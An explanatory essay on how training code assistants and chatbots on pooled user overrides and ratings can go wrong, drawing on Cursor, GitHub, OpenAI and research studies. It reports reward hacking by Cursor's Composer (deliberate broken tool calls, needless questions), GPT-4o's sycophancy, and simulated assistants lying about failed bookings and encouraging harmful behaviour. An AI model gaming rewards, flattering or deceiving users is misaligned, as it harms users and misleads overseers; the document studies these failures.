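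An acceptance can be just as hard to interpret. Some programmers accept a suggestion to read it with colour highlighting, or to see what Copilot will suggest on the next line. Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions and label what they had been doing. The programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

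Microsoft counts how many accepted characters are still in the code after 30 seconds and after five minutes. This measure detects code that the programmer soon deletes, but not a security flaw that nobody notices.

### Cursor's reward for suggestions

With Cursor's example rewards of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, showing a suggestion earns a positive reward on average only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. To use a different threshold θ, a developer can set the rewards to 1 − θ and −θ. Showing a suggestion with a chance of acceptance *p* then earns *p* − θ on average.

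Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive a threshold from the programmer's time:

θ = (time to check + time to wait)/(time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion)

If checking takes 3 seconds, waiting takes none, writing the code by hand takes 15 and tidying up an accepted suggestion takes 3, the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. The formula counts only time, not the harm that accepted code might do later.

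To train the model, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which changes the model's weights in proportion to

*R* ∇log π(*y* | *x*)

where *R* is the reward, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of suggesting *y* in situation *x*, and ∇ stands for the direction of change that raises the log-probability fastest. An accepted suggestion therefore works like an imitation example with a weight of 0.75, while a rejected one pushes its own probability down with a weight of 0.25. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model. Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect their reactions before it can take the next step, which takes one and a half to two hours.

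The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. Programmers were therefore interrupted less often but accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old accept rate was 30%, for example, 1,000 suggestions from the old model would have led to 300 acceptances and 700 rejections. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, with about 303 acceptances and 487 rejections.

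A similar improvement at JetBrains may have reduced the share of code that came from completions. When de Moor and colleagues tested their filter on users of three programming languages, accept rates rose by 33% to 48%, but that share fell by 10% to 14%. The groups had between 62 and 151 users each, too few for the falls to be statistically significant.

### A security fix and an insecure shortcut

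Suppose a programmer is building a login page with a code assistant. The assistant might suggest rewriting a database query so that an attacker cannot run commands through the form, but the programmer is busy with the layout and accepts such fixes only 20% of the time. The assistant might also suggest a line that turns off a certificate check. The programmer accepts that suggestion 60% of the time because it removes an annoying error message, even though it lets an attacker impersonate the server.

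| Suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Average reward | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security fix | 20% | 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 | Withhold it |
| Insecure line | 60% | 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35 | Show it |

Both results would reverse if the developer made a small correction to the reward, adding a bonus *v* whenever a programmer accepts code that makes the program safer and subtracting *v* whenever they accept code that makes it less safe. The fix becomes worth showing once *v* exceeds 0.25, and the insecure line stops being worth showing once *v* exceeds about 0.58. But someone has to work out which suggestions affect security, because this can't be determined from whether the programmer pressed Tab.

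The effect of the fix also depends on what the developer counts as a rejection. Out of 100 showings, 80 end without an acceptance. Suppose that in 50 of those the programmer kept typing and never read the suggestion. If the developer leaves these out, the acceptance rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%, and the average reward rises to +0.15. But leaving them out goes too far, because unread suggestions can still distract people. A penalty of 0.05 for each ignored suggestion would account for this distraction, and the average reward over all 100 showings would still be positive, at +0.05.

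The acceptance rates here are invented, and Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. The mistake could also be hard to undo. Once the model almost never shows the fix, Cursor gets almost no new reactions to it, so the model would keep leaving it out even if programmers became more careful.

### Training an agent on live use

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands over many steps, so a single keystroke is a poor measure of its work. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains it on live use:

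1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor converts their responses into rewards.
2. Cursor uses billions of tokens from these interactions to calculate how to adjust the model.
3. Automated tests check that the new version has not become significantly worse.
4. Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

A full cycle takes about five hours. Live use is appealing because it involves real people. Engineers can simulate the computer an agent works on fairly well, but simulating the person giving it instructions is much harder.

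Cursor A/B tested the results on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users. The agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay fell by 10.3%. The account doesn't give the number of users or the uncertainty of these figures.

The first two measures pool people's reasons for removing an edit or complaining about it.

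Composer also found a way to avoid penalties without doing better work. It uses tools, such as commands for reading files, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which it called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the agent would fail 80% of the time, then trying scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded example scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

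Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and code it never wrote could not lower its score. Nothing in the reward discouraged these questions, so the rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

A reward based on whether people keep or remove edits cannot teach an agent when to ask before making a risky edit. The agent should ask before an edit that would delete customer records, but asking wastes the user's time if the only risk is that they will dislike the variable names. The reward treats both as edits that might lower the score.

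Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users tolerate less than a benchmark lets through and each trick becomes a kind of bug report. That is plausible for failures that get in the user's way. But a line that disables a certificate check makes the program appear to work, so the user has no reason to complain. The line may well stay in the code and count towards the agent's success.

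Judging a long task by its result also makes it hard to correct one bad step. If the agent calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of valid calls, the error barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor inserts a written hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools. Unlike a lower score, the hint can specify what was wrong. It makes the wrong call less probable, and Cursor trains the model towards the new probabilities for that step only. Cursor has used such hints for coding style and how the agent communicates.

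### GitHub's recorded sessions and written criteria

GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025) explains that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. This is partly because longer suggestions have more chances to be wrong. If each line of a five-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. Cursor's simple reward would average 0.65 for suggesting the first line alone and 0.34 for suggesting all five.

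In a 2024 study, Mozannar and colleagues tested for a bias toward short suggestions by training a model on Copilot's log to predict acceptance, then having it score correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut off at every possible length. When the prompt already included part of the solution, the model gave its highest score to a version no longer than a fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, that version was a single token. The bias did not appear when the prompt contained only a description of the problem. Mozannar and colleagues caution that Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, which would have left the model few long ones to learn from.

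GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters programmers keep. Rewarding length can encourage padding, however. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning made completions longer by adding comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary ones.

GitHub relied less on users' reactions to train a newer feature, next edit suggestions, which predicts the next change a programmer will make, possibly a few lines away from the cursor. In November 2025, GitHub reported that it had first trained the model on pull requests from inside the company. The resulting model was too cautious. It tended not to edit unfinished code or the line the programmer was typing, and it often suggested nothing. It also did worse than a general model without the extra training.

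Pull requests contain the finished change but leave out the order of the edits, the attempts that the programmer abandoned, and almost all the moments when an assistant should have suggested nothing. GitHub therefore recorded volunteers at the company as they edited code. A small set of carefully chosen recordings produced better models than a larger, less selective one.

Imitating these recordings taught the model what good edits look like but not what makes an edit bad. GitHub added reinforcement learning, in which a large language model grades each suggestion against written criteria. Engineers regularly read the model's output and update the criteria when they find a new kind of unhelpful edit. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* lists 14 criteria for the later version, including correctness, necessity and fit with the programmer's intent. It also reports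 that models did better with real users when the grader was lenient about showing nothing in doubtful cases.

Written criteria can cover problems that users' keystrokes do not reveal. A grader could fail the line that disables the certificate check even though 60% of programmers would accept it, but only if someone had included security in the criteria and the grader recognised the problem.

GitHub still uses people's reactions to decide which models to release, and it measures acceptances separately from hidden suggestions. The first three columns of figures below show how each release changed from the version it replaced. The last two are products of those changes, assuming that the acceptance and hide rates are shares of the suggestions shown.

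| Release in 2025 | Shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Total accepted | Total hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% | −3% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% | −35% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% | −44% |

The April release gave programmers more of the suggestions they wanted. In May and November, the acceptance rate rose mainly because GitHub, like Cursor, showed fewer suggestions. The total number of hidden suggestions fell sharply in both releases, so the change was probably worthwhile for programmers who had found the feature distracting. Others had asked for a more assertive assistant, and GitHub concedes that no single setting suits everyone.

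In March 2026 GitHub announced that it would begin training on far more of its users' activity. Since 24 April it has used interaction data from people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. The data can include code that users accepted or modified, the surrounding code, comments, file names, how users move around a project, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub does not train on data from Business and Enterprise customers.

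The listed items don't include the user's reason for rejecting a suggestion. GitHub tells users that their data will help its models suggest more secure code, but the only improvement it names from earlier training on Microsoft employees' data is a higher acceptance rate. As the login page example shows, acceptance can rise while security gets worse. Excluding business customers may also matter, because the remaining users probably include a larger share of students and hobbyists, who may be less strict about what they accept.

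### Who accepts, and when

Acceptance also depends on the programmer and what they are doing. The log that Jiang and colleagues studied covers 113 developers on 12 projects over six months. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they or their project had accepted many in the previous week. Developers who had longer gaps between suggestions were also more likely to accept them. A suggestion's length, its similarity to the preceding code and the time it took to generate made little difference.

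Jiang and colleagues built a classifier from 12 features, none of which describes the suggestion on the screen. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, it predicted 92.2% of the decisions correctly. The two most useful features overall were the editor version and the developer's recent acceptance rate.

The importance of the editor version is hard to interpret. Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions, and the company confirmed that editor versions corresponded to versions of the underlying model. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the model's suggestions had become less suited to newer software libraries. If so, the editor version partly reflects code quality. With only 113 developers, the editor version could also help identify particular people or teams.

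Information about the suggestion was more useful for predicting acceptance in Copilot's log. Mozannar and colleagues (2024) used two weeks of data from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions. Their model scored a randomly chosen accepted suggestion above a randomly chosen rejected one 79.5% of the time with information about the suggestion and 63.1% without it, compared with 50% for guessing. That information included a numerical summary of the code's content, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured only length and similarity. The suggestion may therefore have mattered at both companies, even though the simpler measurements did not detect it.

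A filter that relies on people's past behaviour can penalise careful programmers. Someone who reads every suggestion and rejects the insecure ones will have a low acceptance rate, so the filter would show them fewer suggestions of every kind, including security fixes. Similarly, a filter trained on doctors' overrides could silence alerts for the doctors who override most.

The 21 programmers who labelled their own sessions provide the most direct evidence about timing. The table shows how often they accepted a suggestion, depending on what they were doing just before it appeared.

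| Activity just before the suggestion | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a suggestion | 58% |
| Checking a suggestion | 56% |
| Writing new code | 31% |
| Writing a prompt for Copilot | 22% |
| Editing their own code | 17% |

Under Cursor's simple reward, suggestions would average +0.33 when programmers were waiting for one and −0.08 when they were editing their own code. Copilot may be worse at helping with edits than with new code, which could explain some of the gap. The study was also small, with 21 programmers, 11 of whom had never used Copilot before.

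Knowing the programmer's activity raised prediction accuracy for these sessions from 61.9% to 83.6%. This improvement is somewhat exaggerated because some of the activity labels almost determine the answer. For example, "deferring thought" means accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, and programmers accepted 98% of the suggestions on screen when this label applied.

Copilot's log does not record what programmers are doing when they accept or reject a suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues propose letting programmers signal their activity with a keyboard shortcut, or training a model to predict it. The assistant could then withhold suggestions while someone is writing a prompt, when most rejections are probably convenience overrides, and offer several once the prompt is finished.

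## Errors that follow from pooling the types

Pooling overrides that people made for different reasons can cause at least five kinds of error. Some have appeared in experiments and real products, while others are only plausible so far.

### Frequent reasons outweigh grave ones

In Tang and colleagues' severity counts for coding agents, episodes in which the developer lost only effort or trust outnumber those with hard-to-reverse damage by more than 1,300 to one. If a company changed its agent in a way that cut the former by 10% but doubled the latter, the combined count would still fall by almost 10%.

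| Episodes | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only effort or trust | 14,587 | 13,128 | −1,459 |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 11 | 22 | +11 |
| All others | 1,520 | 1,520 | 0 |
| Total | 16,118 | 14,670 | −1,448 |

On a pooled count, the change is a 9% improvement. It is a net loss only if one hard-to-reverse episode does more harm than about 133 effort-only ones (1,459/11). If a typical effort-only episode wastes five minutes, 133 of them waste about 11 hours. Among the 11 cases, restoring deleted user accounts could easily take longer or be impossible, but reinstalling software packages that an agent had downgraded might take less.

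The break-even weight depends heavily on how common grave episodes are, and it rises as they become rarer. If they made up 2% of the total, or 322 episodes, doubling them would cancel out the benefit at a weight of only about 4.5.

The change to the agent is hypothetical. A real improvement, such as following instructions more closely, might reduce both kinds of episode, in which case pooling would do no damage. The error also disappears if the developer weights each episode by its harm, but that requires knowing which episodes are serious.

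### How a reward model combines unrecorded reasons

The weighting is harder to see when a developer trains a reward model on preference pairs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The reason for an override is hidden context whenever the log omits it. The paper proves that, when there is hidden context, standard training ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other options.

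A coding agent asked to free up disk space can delete old files without asking, ask before deleting them, or refuse. People who mainly want to save time prefer these options in that order. People who worry about losing data would most like the agent to ask, and would rather it refuse than delete files without asking.

| Option | Borda count if 70% want to save time | Borda count if 60% want to save time |
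|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | (70% + 70%)/2 = 70% | (60% + 60%)/2 = 60% |
| Ask first | (30% + 100%)/2 = 65% | (40% + 100%)/2 = 70% |
| Refuse | (30% + 0%)/2 = 15% | (40% + 0%)/2 = 20% |

Deleting at once ranks highest if more than two-thirds of the comparisons come from people who want to save time. The ranking is the same whether the worried users would lose a few old screenshots or the only copy of a thesis.

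*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that reward model training ranks options by Borda count. Training converges when each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its actual average. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each option any score. Real reward models learn from sparse comparisons and have to generalise, so they follow the rule only approximately.

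Borda count tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over options that divide them. When 60% of people want to save time, it selects asking first, even though that majority would rather the agent deleted the files at once. Developers can lose this protection if they reduce several people's judgments to a majority vote before training, a practice Halpern and colleagues describe as common. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win, so deleting at once would rank first whenever more than half of people preferred it.

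The outcome also depends on which other options are in the data. If 70% want to save time and the agent can refuse in two slightly different wordings, asking first rises to (30% + 100% + 100%)/3, or 77%, and overtakes deleting at 70%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This is a realistic problem because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer.

Pooling is harmless when people rank two options the same way whatever their reason. Everyone in the example prefers asking to refusing, so asking ranks higher in any mixture. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) includes a formal version of this result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking also matches average benefit if the hidden context acts like random noise that is equally large for every option. That condition is unlikely to hold in a log that includes safety overrides,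 because a danger usually affects some options much more than others.

Collecting more comparisons does not solve the problem of pooling. Suppose an agent's shortcut is worth +3 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, compared with 0 for the ordinary method, so its average value is +1. If the values were +1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1. In both cases exactly half of the users prefer the shortcut, so no algorithm can distinguish the two cases using the comparisons alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related proof that identifying the types of people who made the choices requires rankings of at least three responses. An override normally supplies only a pair.

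### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on a public dataset from Anthropic. Each entry has a conversation and two possible replies. For half the entries, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. The training data didn't indicate which standard the raters had used.

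The models then scored pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One reply in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it agreed with raters about which reply to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
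|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Pooled, with a cautious mean-and-spread score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Pooled, with a cautious ten-level score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pooled model chose the harmful reply almost seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so discarding half the data would not have been a good solution.

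The cautious scores come from the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, called distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each reply a range of scores to represent the disagreement among people. One version gives a mean μ and a spread σ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the predicted probability that reply *a* beats reply *b* is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b)/√(σₐ² + σ_b²))

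The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. With either version, the developer can then rank replies by a pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution. For the version that predicts a mean and a spread, this is about μ − 2.33σ. A safe reply with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2 gets 0.03, so it ranks above a harmful reply with a higher mean of 1 but a spread of 1, which gets −1.33.

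The improvement comes from the pessimism. Without it, the two new models scored the harmful reply higher in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases, both worse than the ordinary pooled model.

The spread can also indicate that a dataset mixes different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the total variation in scores that the text itself accounts for. With the mean-and-spread version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

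However, people can also disagree about harmless responses. If half of users love a joke and half hate it, its spread is large and a cautious score will penalise it. Harmlessness judgments made up half of this dataset. If only one override in a hundred were about safety, those overrides might add too little spread to affect the score much. The researchers tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

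They also had to alter the data to get a clear effect. In the original dataset, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit harmful replies, so a pooled model could infer from the prompt which standard to apply. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The need to relabel suggests that pooling is also safe when the situation reveals the reason for an override. A model may learn that takeovers near cyclists are about safety without anyone labelling them, but only if its input data show the cyclist.

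### Harm that people miss

People can only object to harm that they notice. Suppose an agent can finish a task in two ways. Users override the first, which is safe but slow, 20% of the time. The second uses a dangerous command, which they stop 13.6% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused planted commands. If every override carries the same penalty and silence counts as approval, training will favour the dangerous command.

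*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides experimental evidence for a similar effect. It compares a model trained with an imperfect RLHF reward with one rewarded only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Rewarding correctness made the answers more accurate but raised human approval only slightly, or lowered it. The RLHF reward raised approval much more and led people to approve more wrong answers. The study concludes that the RLHF-trained model had learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong.

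Real users can also approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming an imagined conspiracy. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

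Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were far below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it. This fits the idea that people give low ratings only for harm they recognise. But the method partly produces this pattern, because expressions of regret helped the classifiers identify the second group. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

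Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would show the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected those rated highest by a model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the problem much. The bias in raw thumbs data therefore does not always carry over into a reward model, though this one did not correct it.

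Better supervision would remove the error if people noticed the harm before the system recorded their silence as approval. Where they are unlikely to notice in time, the reward has to include a check that works even if they miss the harm, such as a program's tests.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with a weighted combination of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

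OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores −1 on the main signal and +2 on an added signal from user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the answer's total is −0.4, so training discourages it. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the total is +0.2 and training encourages it. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

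OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for flattery. The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up is likely to do well on such measures whether or not its answers are good for people.

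The release ran from 24 to 25 April. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would test for flattery before releases, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and let some users try models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

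The episode only partly supports the argument about pooling. A thumbs-up looks the same whether the answer was correct or just pleasant, and OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says each change may have contributed. It has not published a comparison with a model that differed only in the thumbs signal. Even that comparison would not show whether sorting the ratings by reason would have helped, because users who enjoy flattery may sincerely say the answer was good.

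### Prevented harm disappears from outcome data

If people prevent a fraction *e* of the harm a system would have caused, outcome data contain only the remaining 1 − *e*. At *e* = 90%, the system looks ten times safer than it would be without supervision.

Of the visible resolutions in Tang and colleagues' coding sessions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back, and only 2.99% came from the agent correcting itself. They warn that the low rate of serious damage may depend on developers watching closely. In command-line sessions, 41% of damaging episodes reached beyond the code to the wider project, the computer's configuration or outside systems, compared with 16% in code editors. People tend to delegate larger tasks on the command line, but the agents and tasks also differ, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of supervision.

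Hospitals face the same problem when software predicts an emergency and doctors prevent it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it flags 100 patients whose risk without treatment is 60%, and prompt treatment prevents 40 of the 60 expected cases. The hospital's data then show 20 cases, so the system appears to have overstated the risk threefold. If its developers lower the prediction to 20% and the alarm sounds only above 30%, doctors will get no warning about the next 100 such patients.

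An opposite loop can make a harmful prediction look accurate. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients do not get one and die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance. If no doctor overrides the refusal, the data will not show that some of these patients could have lived. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses such cases and adds that a drop in a model's measured ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients can be a sign that it is helping.

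Both medical examples are hypothetical. The effect follows from the arithmetic, but its size in practice is uncertain. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that developers still lack good methods for distinguishing a successful intervention from a change in the patients.

Developers can avoid the error if they can estimate what would have happened without the intervention. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials in which randomly chosen hospitals or wards use the system and others do not. For cars, developers can use replay to make the estimate. Training directly on overrides also avoids the error, because the prevented crash still appears as a takeover, but not if the developer keeps only the takeovers that ended in real damage.

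### Active users supply more labels

Suppose 90 patient users each override a system once a week and 10 impatient users each override it 20 times. The impatient users supply 200 of the 290 overrides, or 69%, although they are 10% of the users. If each user's overrides had the same total weight, their share would fall to 10%.

Labels concentrate this way in real logs, as with the 40 prescribers who triggered almost half of the kidney alerts. Whether this makes a trained system worse depends on who the active users are. If they are experts who catch more errors, weighting everyone equally would discard some of the best evidence. If active and inactive users object to the same things, the imbalance does no harm.

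Who gives feedback can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data during 2025, but they could not tell whether the conversations or the people rating them had changed. For instance, if a better model makes fewer simple mistakes, users complain about them less, and other feedback becomes a larger share of the log.

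*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that paid annotators' working conditions could systematically change which answers they prefer. It presents this effect as plausible and testable, not as established.

Users could also distort the data deliberately, since Borda count rewards some forms of dishonest voting. In the disk-space example with 60% of users in a hurry, asking first won with 70%. If the hurried users falsely claimed to prefer a refusal to being asked, asking first would fall to 40%, and deleting at once would win with 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to submit. These possibilities follow from the voting rule, and there seems to be no documented case of users exploiting them in an override log.

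### Doing less or hiding the fault

A system can reduce overrides by doing better work, by attempting less, or by making its faults harder to see. A penalty that pools all types of override rewards all three equally. Cursor's commercial agent Composer learned to avoid penalties by doing less, through broken tool calls and unnecessary questions.

The clearest evidence of models learning to hide errors comes from a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one task, the user wanted to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. Over several rounds of training,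 the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if it had not yet tried to book.

Lying was rewarded because of when users rated the conversation. Suppose an honest report of the error gets a thumbs-up 30% of the time, and a false confirmation gets one whenever the user has not yet discovered the lie. Lying then gets more approval if users discover fewer than 70% of the lies before rating. Most travellers would find out much later. The incentive disappears if users rate the conversation after the trip, or if the reward depends on the airline's record of the booking.

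Williams and colleagues also simulated people seeking advice from a chatbot therapist, some of whom rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. Averaging over many users does not always dilute a harmful signal, because a model that can distinguish the groups can earn high ratings from both.

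The experiments show that training on ordinary ratings can produce bad behaviour without anyone intending it. They do not show how common such behaviour is in real products, because the users were simulated and the situations were designed to reward it. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations before training helped in some cases, but in others the assistant learned subtler manipulation.

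### The case for pooling

Despite these errors, there are good reasons to pool, most obviously that it provides more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a model that estimates each pair of responses separately with a reward model that gives each response one score. With 10 responses and 20 judgments on each of the 45 pairs, the first model can use only 20 judgments for any pair, while the second has 180 that bear on each response's score. This makes the reward model more accurate if a single scale of quality exists, but there may be no such scale when people judge for different reasons.

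Pooling comparisons made for different reasons can still be worthwhile if people with those reasons mostly prefer the same reply. Suppose a log contains 2,500 comparisons of two replies, but only 25 come from people concerned about safety. The developer wants to know what share of safety-minded people prefer the first reply.

| True share among safety-minded people | Share among everyone | Typical error using the 25 comparisons | Typical error using all 2,500 |
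|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 20% | 55% | 8 points | 35 points |

The larger sample gives the better estimate when the two groups differ by only 5 points, but the small sample gives a much better one when they differ greatly.

Sorting overrides by reason also introduces errors. In the example of Tesla drivers who sometimes tap a reason at random, only 5 of the 25 takeovers marked Critical were critical. A developer who gave each of the 25 a weight of 133 would mostly amplify ordinary complaints. Pooling avoids this risk and requires no labelling.

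Separate tests before release can catch known dangers that someone has thought to test for, but they can't reliably replace training that prevents grave events. OpenAI's tests missed flattery, and Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Tests with ordinary users are also poor at detecting rare damage. The 11 hard-to-reverse episodes came from 20,574 coding sessions, about one in 1,870. If a new version of the agent doubled that rate, a trial of 1,000 sessions would still have about a 34% chance of including no such episode, compared with 59% for the old version. A company that relies on testing to make up for pooled training therefore has to create dangerous situations deliberately, as Anthropic did with its planted commands.

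## Training with the types kept apart

A developer who wants to avoid these errors can ask people to judge harm and quality separately, infer people's motives from their behaviour, or search existing data for the reasons behind people's choices.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

For its language model *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators compare responses for helpfulness in one stage and for safety in another, where they also added a safety label. Meta then trained a separate reward model on each set of judgments. *BeaverTails* (2023) found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and whether people had labelled it safe, which is a reason to keep the two judgments apart.

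Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built a complete training method on this separation:

1. Annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations and self-harm, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. They compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness.
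3. A reward model *R* learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model *C* learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximise the average *R* while keeping the average *C* below a limit.

The cost model needs both comparisons and labels. If *y*₁ is the more harmful answer in a pair and *y*₂ the less harmful one, the loss is

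−log σ(*C*(*y*₁) − *C*(*y*₂)) − log σ(*s*₁*C*(*y*₁)) − log σ(*s*₂*C*(*y*₂))

where *s* is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The comparison puts the answers in order, and the labels push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. Suppose *y*₁ is harmful and *y*₂ is safe. Costs of 2 and −1 give a loss of 0.49. Costs of 4 and 1 differ by the same amount, but the loss is 1.38 because the safe answer is on the wrong side of zero.

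Without a fixed zero, a limit on the cost would have no meaning. This matters for override logs because a safety override indicates only that the person thought their own action was safer than the system's, not whether the system's action was unacceptable.

To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable price on harm. The language model maximises

average *R* − λ(average *C* + *d*)

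where −*d* is the limit. After each step, λ changes according to

ln λ(new) = ln λ + αλ(average *C* + *d*)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. In their second round of training, λ started at 0.5, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3, so *d* was 3. Suppose the model's answers have an average cost of −1, which is 2 above the limit. Then ln λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04, and λ goes from 0.5 to 0.52. If the average stayed at −1, λ would pass 1 after 13 updates, and the cost would then carry more weight than the reward. If the average were −5 instead, λ would fall to 0.48 and the model could concentrate more on being helpful.

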